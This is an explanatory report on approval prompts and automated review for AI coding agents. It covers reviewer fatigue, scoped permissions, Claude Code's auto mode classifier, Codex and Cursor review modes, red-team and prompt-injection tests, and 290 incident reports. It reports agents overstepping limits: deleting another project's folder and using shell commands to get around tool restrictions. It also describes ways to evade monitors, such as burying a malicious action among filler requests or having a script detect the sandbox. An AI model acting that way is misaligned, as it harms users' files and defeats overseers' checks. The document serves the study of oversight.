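| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The totals are high partly because the guard was poor at identifying which of these actions were dangerous. To catch all the dangerous ones, it had to ask about almost all the safe ones too.

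An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones that trigger approval requests. In Turan's simulation, when a guard requests approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. When a guard requests approval for 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 filler actions. This comparison overstates the second guard's advantage because it apparently assumes that both guards would refer the malicious action to the reviewer. A guard that requests approval less often is also more likely to allow the malicious action without review.

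Turan states that the benefit of asking less follows from the assumed decline, and that nobody has fitted the curve for that decline to real people. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even overnight. Fatigue depends only on the number of requests, so a hundred identical requests are as tiring as a hundred different ones. By one person's judgment, 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, but 52 of those only warranted a human check, so a reviewer who approved them may have been right.

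The example's most important assumption is that reviewers start out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Suppose reliability starts at 17% and falls steadily to 5% by the 50th request. In the example, reviewers asked about all 100 actions would then let through 9.2 of the ten dangerous ones, compared with 8.8 if they were asked about only the 30 riskiest. Asking less often greatly improves safety only if reviewers read carefully before they tire. If they perform like these testers, nearly all the protection has to come from something other than their review.

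### Permission limited to a boundary

One way to ask users less often is to apply each answer to similar later actions. An ordinary "Always allow" option does this badly because it usually covers every use of a tool.

ConLeash, the system behind *Options, Not Clicks*, limits each permission with a four-part boundary: where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, and whether the action reads, changes or deletes something. When the agent asks to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow access to one file, the folder or something broader. Later searches within that boundary run without asking the user. If the agent then searches the user's home directory, ConLeash asks again. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override any permission. A language model classifies each call, but ConLeash uses fixed rules to make the decision, so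 the same classification always leads to the same result.

A user study of ConLeash had 16 participants, only three of whom said they normally read requests carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always allow" just to make requests go away. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran because an earlier permission covered them. Participants chose ConLeash's limited form of "Always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited form in the ordinary interface.

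The 41.9% figure measures convenience. It doesn't show that ConLeash interrupted people less than the ordinary interface would have, since an unlimited "Always allow" also removes later requests. ConLeash may be safer because its permissions were narrower, so a call that exceeded them produced a new request. But the study didn't measure harmful approvals, and a participant who approves ordinary requests without checking them may do the same with that one.

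There is better evidence that ConLeash detects when an agent goes beyond what the user has permitted. The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls, and judged that 291 calls exceeded the user's permissions. In one session, for example, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls (95.5%), while permitting a whole tool at once would have flagged none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six, but it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has permitted.

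A boundary crossing is not necessarily harmful. The researchers labeled the crossings by their own definition, so the 95.5% measures how well ConLeash applies that definition. About one call in five crossed a boundary, and many of those calls were probably proper steps in the developer's work, so a reviewer would still have to pick out the harmful ones.

Asking less often could make harmful requests easier to catch. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, and about a fifth of calls cross a boundary, including every harmful one, then a reviewer who sees only the crossings will get about one harmful request in 200. People miss a smaller share of bad cases when those cases are less rare, so this alone might raise the catch rate a little. But an injected action that stays inside the boundary produces no request. In the invoice example, a user who had allowed attachments from the project folder to go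 to the auditor might never be asked about sending report.csv, unless the system had marked the raw rows as sensitive.

A prohibition could close that gap if the software interpreted it correctly. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". This is more promising than Yan's standing rules, which blocked less overreach than asking every time. But Yan's participants had to cover a whole day with four broad categories, while ConLeash's users wrote a specific restriction for a task in front of them.

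### Predicting the reviewer's answer

Software could also learn to answer as the user would. Wu and colleagues (not the team behind the developer survey) tried this with the data-sharing choices described earlier, from their study of 205 people. They gave a language model a person's age group, education, attitudes to privacy and past decisions, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The model then predicted whether that person would share a given item, such as a passport number, with a given tool.

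| Past decisions available | Correct predictions | Shared against the person's wishes | Withheld against the person's wishes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 0.91 |
| From 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 1.47 |
| From 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 2.07 |

The middle columns are shares of the items the person would have withheld or shared, and the d′ values are calculated from them. Giving the model a few of a person's past decisions raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Without them, the model did worse than a program that always shares, which would have been right 69.3% of the time because people chose to share that often. Accuracy therefore overstates how well the model did. The third column matters most for safety. Even with the longest history, the model would have shared about one in seven of the items people wanted to withhold.

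The model can leave uncertain cases to the user. When it answered only the cases where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the decisions, leaving the rest to users.

The test was also easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues scored the model only on items that people had chosen always or never to share. They left out every answer of "ask me next time", and those are probably the cases in which a person's wishes depend most on the circumstances. The model did badly for people whose choices varied between areas of life. It was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared information freely about travel and health but not about shopping and money. Several of the participants whose choices varied most rated privacy as very important and distinguished between sensitive and ordinary data, so the people who choose most carefully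 may be among the hardest to predict.

A model that accurately predicts a person's decisions also copies their mistakes. Participants in this study often shared data the task didn't need when they believed it was necessary, and the model counts as correct when it predicts that they will. The test also didn't involve an attack. If a hijacked tool asked for an item the user normally shares, its request would look like any other.

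The training decisions here came from people the researchers had made alert to privacy, whereas a deployed product would learn from ordinary clicks, some made by people who were rushed or tired. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise a related concern about the agents themselves, that developers may train later models on feedback from people whose oversight has already weakened. A system that learned from a tired reviewer's careless approvals would approve similar requests automatically, without anyone seeing them.

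## Modes that let coding agents act without asking

Software that predicts how a user would answer approval requests is still at the research stage, but coding agents already have four kinds of settings that let them run tool calls without asking for approval.

| Setting | Who decides | What happens to cleanup.py |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | The user, in advance, for a whole class of calls | It runs if the user has allowed Python commands, whatever the script contains |
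| Sandbox | Whoever set the limits, which the operating system enforces | It runs, but typically can't change files outside the project or reach the internet |
| Bypass mode | The agent alone | It runs with the user's full access to the machine |
| Model-reviewed mode | A second model, just before the call | It runs if the model judges it safe and in line with the user's request |

A sandbox limits the damage an action can do but doesn't check whether the action makes sense. A sandboxed script can still delete the project's own files, and when a legitimate command needs something outside the sandbox, the agent often has to ask to leave it. Products also combine these settings. For example, an agent in bypass mode can work inside a sandbox, or a second model can review only the calls that need to leave the sandbox.

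The wording of an allow rule determines how much an agent can do without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to edit one file outside the project. One option was to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place. Choosing it would have allowed far more than the edit on the screen.

### How many users have stopped answering requests

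Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some or all shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code it is given. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, only about 1.5% had narrower rules alone. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

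OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another agent in bypass mode.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both people who run everything unchecked and people who once exempted a harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of users work that way, because heavy users account for more sessions.

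Anthropic gave approval rates for Claude Code of 93% in March and 97% in August. These figures aren't enough to establish a trend, because Anthropic doesn't say which period, users or requests either one covers. Auto mode also became available in between, so some of the people who most disliked requests had probably stopped receiving them by August.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among Claude Code users who had signed up since September 19, 2025, experienced users let more actions run automatically but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

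Anthropic takes the second result as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. But people who turn off approval requests can no longer stop an action by denying it, only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise as people changed modes even if they paid no more attention than before. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm isn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

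### How auto mode screens a tool call

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise use bypass mode. Its engineering post from March 2026 and its *Configure auto mode* documentation describe what happens to each call:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call and an "ask" rule produces an approval request. Tools that can only read or search run at once, as do calls covered by a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands.
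2. Changes to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, the classifier. It gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that verdict is to block, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Its second verdict is final.
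5. An allowed call runs. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.
6. When a tool returns a web page, a file or other output, separate software scans it for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier, and removes tool output so that instructions planted there never reach it. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

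Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, turning off security logs and skipping a required review. A few exceptions allow actions such as installing packages the project already lists.

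Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second verdict removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If the 52 cases are treated as harmful requests and the ordinary calls as legitimate ones, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from −0.07 to +0.85, so the full system is better at telling the two groups apart but also much more biased toward approval. Both d′ values are probably inflated, because most ordinary calls are easy to recognize as harmless.

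The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases all come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might miss a larger share of those cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The company acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews each action.

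A block is weak evidence that the classifier prevented harm. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the published rates imply about five needless blocks for every useful one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything harmful. Needless blocks do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way.

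### From opt-in preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. A project's files can't switch a user into auto mode or bypass mode, so a malicious project can't use them to turn off permission requests. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

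Other makers have added similar modes, but not all of them have made model review the default.

| Product | Usual starting point | Model-reviewed mode | What happens when the model objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Model review | Auto mode | The agent looks for another way, and the user steps in after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Sandbox, with requests to the user for anything outside it | Auto-review, optional | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and its turn ends after repeated refusals |
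| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Requests to the user | Assisted permissions, optional | The user gets an approval request |
| Cursor | Model review | Auto-review | The agent tries another way or asks the user |

Codex relies more on its sandbox than Claude Code does. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Another model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the mode gives the agent no new access and only changes who answers a request to leave the sandbox.

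The Codex reviewer reads tool output and the agent's visible messages, both of which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. The reviewer can therefore check where a value came from, but it is also exposed to planted instructions. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach and approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Those rates imply a d′ of about 3.7, close to auto mode's 3.6, but each company wrote its own test. OpenAI also treated every request that a user had approved as legitimate, so refusing a harmful request that a user had carelessly approved would have counted as an error.

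In April, GitHub (2026) listed three permission levels for Copilot in VS Code: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, in which the agent approves its own actions and keeps working until the task is finished. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* now lists Manual (the default), Assisted (a model judges each call) and "Allow all". Sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always use "Allow all". Since June, companies have been able to forbid bypass mode for their employees (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

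Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has moved furthest from asking the user. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. People who want the old behavior can use an empty allow list. Cursor's reviewing model can open the files that a command would run, so it could read cleanup.py before deciding.

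Some users have changed modes without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that approval requests came with an "Enable Auto-review" box already ticked. Approving one command with the box ticked changed the user's overall setting. Cursor conceded that this didn't make consent clear enough, but pointed out that Auto-review still checks risky commands. Reviewers who approve by reflex are the least likely to notice the box, so the change would mostly affect people who hadn't decided to make it.

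### Evidence that model review is safer

Anthropic supports the new default with an experiment with 1,053 testers and an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. The analysis covered sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

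These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often each mode's sessions were flagged. If the safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 1,000. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. They could just as well have been flagged less often, which would make auto mode look even better.

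Users also chose their own mode, as auto mode was still optional at the time. Early adopters may have been better at setting up projects safely, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and either difference would make auto mode look safer. However, Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, a comparison by session understates its safety per action. An AI grader could also make systematic mistakes, but these would bias the comparison only if they affected one mode more than the other. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

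Anthropic also paid two outside firms to attack auto mode. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, added artificial attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though that figure includes the attacks used for the improvement. The classifier also improved on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

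Trajectory Labs, the other firm, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. A reviewer made a clearer difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes an outside researcher's attacks in August, which still succeeded against auto mode in most attempts, though the samples were very small.

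Auto mode has looked weaker at handling unclear instructions than at handling prompt injection. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on requests that deliberately left the target or scope ambiguous, and found a miss rate far above Anthropic's 17%. Their cases concentrate on the classifier's known weakness, deciding how much the user has agreed to, so the miss rate in everyday work should be lower.

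### Judging a command by its text

A more basic limit is that the classifier usually judges a command without knowing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command can delete the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

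To measure the effect of this blindness, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, an existing set in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly causes harm.

| | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-tool tasks | Safe twins blocked |
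|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Caper, the researchers' own system, first runs the command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace with no internet access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. A model then uses that record to decide whether to allow the command. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the earlier state, and the agent tries something else.

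These figures don't measure the product people use, because the researchers kept Claude Code's rules and two-step procedure but replaced Anthropic's models with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The row without review also comes from a different setup, and its nine-point gap from auto mode on the hidden-tool tasks could easily be due to chance. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is sounder because both used the same agent, deciding model and surrounding software. The hidden-tool tasks favor Caper because the researchers designed them around the problem it solves, so its smaller advantage on SABER is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

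Harm and false alarms both fell only when the reviewer saw the command's observed effects. When the researchers gave the same model the full conversation without a record of effects, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm further but left false alarms unchanged.

A malicious script could get past Caper by detecting the sandbox and behaving normally there, or by spreading its damage over several harmless-looking commands. The researchers tested neither case. Some tasks also need internet access, and rolling back a workspace can't retrieve data that has already been sent out.

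### What 290 reports of damaged files add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how such protections have failed in practice, using 290 public reports about 13 coding agents. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Where a report indicated whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

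| What contributed | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, ignored an instruction or followed a planted one | 168 |
| The agent's built-in protections failed or didn't fit the work | 218 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval request didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

A report can appear in several rows. The 80 cases of automatic approval involve users who let every action run without a second model checking it. They are not evidence against auto mode, because the collection of reports ended in the month auto mode was previewed.

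The largest row shows how rules and sandboxes can fail. In 77 reports, the agent used a shell command to get around a restriction on another tool, for example by printing a file it wasn't allowed to open. In 52, a filter judged a command by its wording and missed its effect, the same weakness that Caper addresses. In 41, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed inside it. Sandboxes that block too much also push people toward bypass mode.

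The researchers propose letting the agent work freely and making its changes reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back all changes until the user reviews them at the end, and asks during the task only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, the user had to answer fewer questions and the agent succeeded just as often. However, this approach depends on someone noticing the damage. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' hidden-tool tasks, where the agent saw a summary of its changes but no person reviewed them, 35.3% still ended in harm.

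### Who should have the last word

Willison objected to auto mode when he wrote about its preview in March, arguing that a model's judgment varies and so can't guarantee anything. He prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access as the default. He also criticized the exception for packages that a project already lists. If the project doesn't specify an exact version, installing the package may bring in a release that an attacker has tampered with, as had happened to LiteLLM, a widely used package, the morning he wrote. Neither a model nor a person could detect the tampering by reading only the command.

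The objection is strongest against using auto mode as the only protection. A sandbox and a reviewing model cover different failures, since the sandbox can't distinguish the project files the user wants to keep from the rest, and the model may miss some leaks. Codex and Cursor use both, and Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that agents can't do without human decisions. They say that a model judging an action has to start from the user's request, which is often vague, and that no model can supply facts the user never stated. They add that anyone who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model judging it. Anthropic's results support the first point, because most of the misses it examined came from misreading what the user had agreed to. Wang and colleagues also cited as evidence that, as of April 2026,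 none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument is now weaker, because within months Claude Code and Cursor had made a model the usual first judge of risky actions, though both still let users set rules that override it.

Asking for approval doesn't automatically help when a decision depends on facts the user never stated. The user can supply those facts only by stopping to think about the action, which most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't do. Some engineers who use auto mode every day review actions themselves only where they expect such facts to matter. Vorwerck describes one at Gusto who checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, returns to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. At the health company Garner Health, an engineering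 manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are examples of a sensible division of work and not evidence of how most people use it. No published study appears to have measured whether people who review only selected actions catch more harmful ones than people who answer every request.
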